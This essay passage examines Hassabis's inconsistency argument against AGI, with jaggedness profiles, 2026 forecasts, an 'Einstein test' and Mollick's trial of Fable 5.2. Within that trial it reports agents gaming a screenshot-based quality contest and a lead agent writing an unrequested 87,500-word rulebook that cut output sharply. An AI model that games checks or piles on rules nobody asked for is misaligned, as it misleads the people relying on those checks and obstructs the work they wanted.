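Overall scores can also hide differences between leading models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but loses to it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

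### Jaggedness profiles

Morris and colleagues propose publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses alongside its average score. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The resulting z-score is 0 for a model that matches the average person and 1 for one that is one standard deviation better. They cap z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that any one extreme result has less effect. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across tasks.

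They illustrate the method with two benchmarks, the AIME mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure Gemini became both better and smoother, but two tasks are far too few to establish that, and the authors give the numbers only as an example. The tasks also have different human baselines, since the mathematics score compares the model with people who are unusually good at the subject.

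The index measures only the spread of a system's scores, so it would not settle whether the system meets Hassabis's condition. A model that was equally bad at everything would have a J of 0. A model with z-scores of 3 in mathematics and 0 in visual puzzles would have a J of 1.50, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it matched the average person on its weaker task. Hassabis objects to failures on things that people find easy, so the lowest scores matter more to his argument than the spread. Morris and colleagues treat AGI as a minimum level of general ability that some of a system's abilities will exceed. They expect AI to stay jagged and think the idea of AGI still holds. On their view, a jagged system could be an AGI if its weakest abilities were good enough.

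A profile with a single score for each task can also miss failures that depend on wording. Testers could fix this by writing each question in several ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

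## How the argument fared as models improved, 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, which he put five to ten years away (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Hassabis took a position between them, that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs".

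Kahn's list of gaps from Davos includes learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning, but not consistency. Hassabis also wanted the highest levels of human creativity. AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures, but he considered coming up with an important conjecture "much harder".

### Three gaps

In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Hassabis named three weaknesses in AI, again including a lack of consistency, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*.

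The first was continual learning, which means continuing to learn from experience after release. Developers train a model and then freeze it. A user can correct a mistake during a conversation, but the correction doesn't change the model, which may make the same mistake for the next user. Giving the model more text to work from is only a partial remedy. *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a Hassabis interview by 图灵人工智能, reports him saying in June that a long context can't provide long-term intelligence, and that AI agents also need to consolidate and keep memories.

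The second was long-term planning. Models could handle short tasks but, unlike people, could not form coherent strategies over years. The third was consistency. Hassabis again contrasted models' olympiad gold medals with their simple errors on reworded questions.

Only the third gap belongs to the argument from inconsistency. A model could answer every elementary question correctly in every wording and still be unable to learn anything new, so on Hassabis's view, removing the jaggedness would not be enough for AGI. The gaps may still be connected, because a model that kept learning could overcome a weak spot as soon as someone corrected its mistake, although this would help only with weak spots that people had found.

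### The Einstein test

In February 2026, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), Hassabis turned his earlier question about Einstein and relativity into a test. Developers would give a system only scientific knowledge from before 1901. The system would pass if it independently reached Einstein's 1905 results, which include special relativity, E = mc², and explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion.

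The cut-off prevents the system from recalling the answers, but it also makes the test hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Einstein's paper on light also used measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, which a strict cut-off would withhold. Testers who know the answer can easily reveal it in their questions, since even asking whether time passes at the same rate for every observer would suggest a large part of special relativity.

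Testers would also need to limit the number of answers. If a thousand copies of a system each proposed a theory and one proposed relativity, the system would have produced the right theory without recognising it. Requiring a single submission, with reasons for preferring it, would solve this.

A system that derived relativity but miscounted the letters in "barrier" would pass the Einstein test and fail Hassabis's consistency condition, because the test measures a system's best performance and the condition concerns its worst.

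### A forecast that moved out and came back

In a talk at Stanford, Hassabis said AGI was "only a few years away". The automatic transcript that McDowell (2026) published in June gives his date as "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year", where "20, 30" almost certainly means 2030. In October, by then chair of Google DeepMind, he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. The headline of Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* quotes him.

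| Date of forecast | Forecast | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| June 2026 (publication) | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Press reports in October said that Hassabis's forecast kept getting shorter. 程, for example, writes that he held to five to ten years for a long time before shortening it to three to five at the start of 2026. This account omits that he had already said three to five years in January 2025. His October forecast falls entirely within the period he gave in January 2025, so he became more cautious during 2025 and then returned to roughly his earlier view, with a narrower range.

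The reported reasons for the change mostly concern what AI can newly do. At Stanford, Hassabis said that agents and tool use had started to become useful in people's work, and that several things he had expected later had arrived together. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) says that the October forecast was based partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. These developments don't show whether models make simple mistakes less often.

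It is less clear whether he still made consistency a condition in October. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the Journal interview, he thinks AGI should differ from current models in its ability to think "послідовно" and to offer original ideas. The word can mean "consistently", which would keep the condition, but also "in sequence". None of the reports quotes him as saying the gap in consistency is closing.

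### What the mathematics changes

AI's best results in mathematics improved greatly during 2026. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November, 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. They took 30 hours and had almost no human help. Anthropic's first attempt had taken 11 days, with specially built software and guidance from researchers. AI systems also proved major open theorems that autumn.

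These results strengthen Premise 2 of Hassabis's argument, that AI can do some very hard things. They don't directly test Premise 3, that it also makes simple mistakes. Even a flawless formal proof is weak evidence of reliability, because the checking program catches the errors. If the checker rejects every wrong step, a model that gets each step right only half the time needs two attempts per step on average, and its finished proof contains no mistakes. The same model would almost certainly make mistakes in a long calculation that nobody checked.

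The results also leave open whether AI can invent. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem starts from an existing human proof. Proving an open theorem requires new ideas, but someone else has usually chosen the question. At Davos, Hassabis had asked for systems that find the important questions themselves.

### Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study who had suggested the term "Jagged AGI" in 2025, provides better evidence about the low points. He used Fable 5.2 before its release and published his findings on 9 November in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and judged the model "almost" AGI by that standard.

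He first asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could share in a post. Fable made a video in one attempt, using only code, and he rated it at the level of a human expert. He then tried harder and more varied work.

| Task | What Fable produced | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a small USB keyboard into a games console | Six playable games on the first try, without public instructions | Mollick reports no failure |
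| Launch a business to earn at least $20,000 a year | A plan to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public projects, using records from 201 local governments | Mollick stopped it before launch and doubted that it could run the business consistently by itself |
| Recreate W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course | A website covering 35 major works, with no major errors found | The first version was dull and the next childish; some readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them |
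| Do original research on entrepreneurship | A paper that at first reading beat what he expects of a second-year doctoral student | The paper grew to 182 pages, because Fable answered each criticism with more analysis and cut nothing |
| Build 3D worlds | More than 450 worlds, drawn entirely by code | Teams of agents repeated ideas and created a large bureaucracy |

According to 新智元's account of the last project, Fable's agents built 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied, and three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told the system to stop building and polish what it had. The agents set up a contest in which other agents judged whether each new version beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots. Teams soon worked only on what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules,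 then added more as new problems appeared.

Twelve days later the rulebook, which Mollick had never asked for, had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and production had fallen from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. He eventually had Fable assemble a separate team of agents to act as management consultants, and production rose above 30 a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

Two of the gaps Hassabis named in New Delhi may help explain this. The agents could not learn permanently from a mistake, so they wrote a rule after each one, and reading the rules then took up much of every agent's working context. Planning failed too, since no agent assessed whether all the checks still served the original purpose. But Mollick accepts some of the blame for a vague instruction and points out that people also create bureaucracies.

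He concludes that "the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The main weakness he found was in taste and judgment, especially in recognising when work was not yet good enough. If he is right, Hassabis's usual examples of counting and school mathematics are out of date for the best models, and Premise 3 needs new ones. The Auden website could be one. A first-year student could have pointed out that Fable's first version was boring, so Fable still failed at something people find easy. But this failure is much harder to prove than a miscounted letter, because people can reasonably disagree about what is boring.

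The trial can't show that simple errors have gone. Mollick chose a few large projects and did not ask the model thousands of elementary questions in different wordings, the kind of test in which Hassabis expects to find mistakes. Fable 5, an earlier model in the same family, had failed on nearly all of ActiveVision's pictures. Mollick's experience is still good evidence that simple errors no longer stand out in the kind of work he chose.

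### Whether AGI has already arrived

Mollick's definition uses the word "most" twice, whereas Hassabis said at Davos that he wanted every human cognitive capability, "and I mean all". A system could fail at many things and still meet Mollick's definition. The best case for calling such a system general is that generality and skill differ. In the 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Mollick conceded that a calculator is also superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. He argued that AI differs because it can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for.

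Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further, saying in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, the first large language models were already general, even though they did most things badly, and jaggedness lowers a system's level of intelligence without making it less general.

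A story Hassabis told at Stanford gives this position some support. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, Kasparov impressed Hassabis more, because he could play the machine on equal terms and also speak five languages and drive a car, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Today's language models are closer to Kasparov than to Deep Blue in breadth, since the same model can write a contract and discuss a poem. Lack of breadth therefore can't be Hassabis's main reason for excluding them, and he has to rely on their unreliability and the abilities they still lack.

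Some other researchers deny that current models are AGI, but their reasons have little to do with simple mistakes. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that Astra mainly did things he could do himself, only faster, and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thinks a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less text.

In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". BusterDog (2026), in *OpenAI’s next big AI model has ‘entered the AGI era’*, a forum repost of an article in The Verge, quotes his firmest statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there". He was vaguer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission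 concept or spiritual concept".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on a podcast days earlier that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". Both quotations come from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that cites The Guardian.

Altman has a point, because people who agree on everything a model can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. But the definition matters when someone uses the word to make a claim. Under Hassabis's definition, unlike Mollick's, calling a system AGI implies that a user could give it an unfamiliar task without first checking whether it falls in a weak area. A customer who assumed Hassabis's meaning when the speaker meant Mollick's could trust the system too much.

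Brockman's best argument is that no sharp line separates AGI from what came before, so people may look back and place its arrival at about this time. Hassabis's October forecast that AGI was two to three years away implies that he disagrees, though the difference in dates is small. At Stanford, months before Brockman's announcement, Hassabis had complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements and suggested that the public might be detecting motives such as raising money.

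AI may also become superhuman in one field after another, as may be happening in mathematics, before any system is general in Hassabis's sense. He has no reason to object, because much of the benefit he hopes for doesn't depend on consistency across every task. He told the Stanford audience that he would have preferred to develop AGI more slowly while building specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases.

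### Short forecasts and missing capabilities

A forecast of AGI in two to three years seems hard to reconcile with all the advances Hassabis has said are still needed. If AGI needs four advances, in continual learning, long-term planning, consistency and original thought, and each independently has an 80% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For even odds, each would need a chance of about 84%.

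The best answer to the complaint is that the advances may not be independent. Better memory could help with both continual learning and planning. If two breakthroughs would supply all four abilities, and each had the same 80% chance, the chance of getting both would be 64%. That fits his estimate at Davos of "one or two more breakthroughs", but the answer holds only if the gaps share causes, which nobody has shown.

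He could also have shortened the forecast because progress sped up, even if every gap was still open. That reasoning fits abilities that are already improving steadily, such as chess or formal proof, better than it fits continual learning, which may need a method nobody has found. Faster progress on existing methods might not lead to one. The near end of his forecast moved from 2031 to 2028 between January and October, but he is not reported to have called any gap closed in the October interview.
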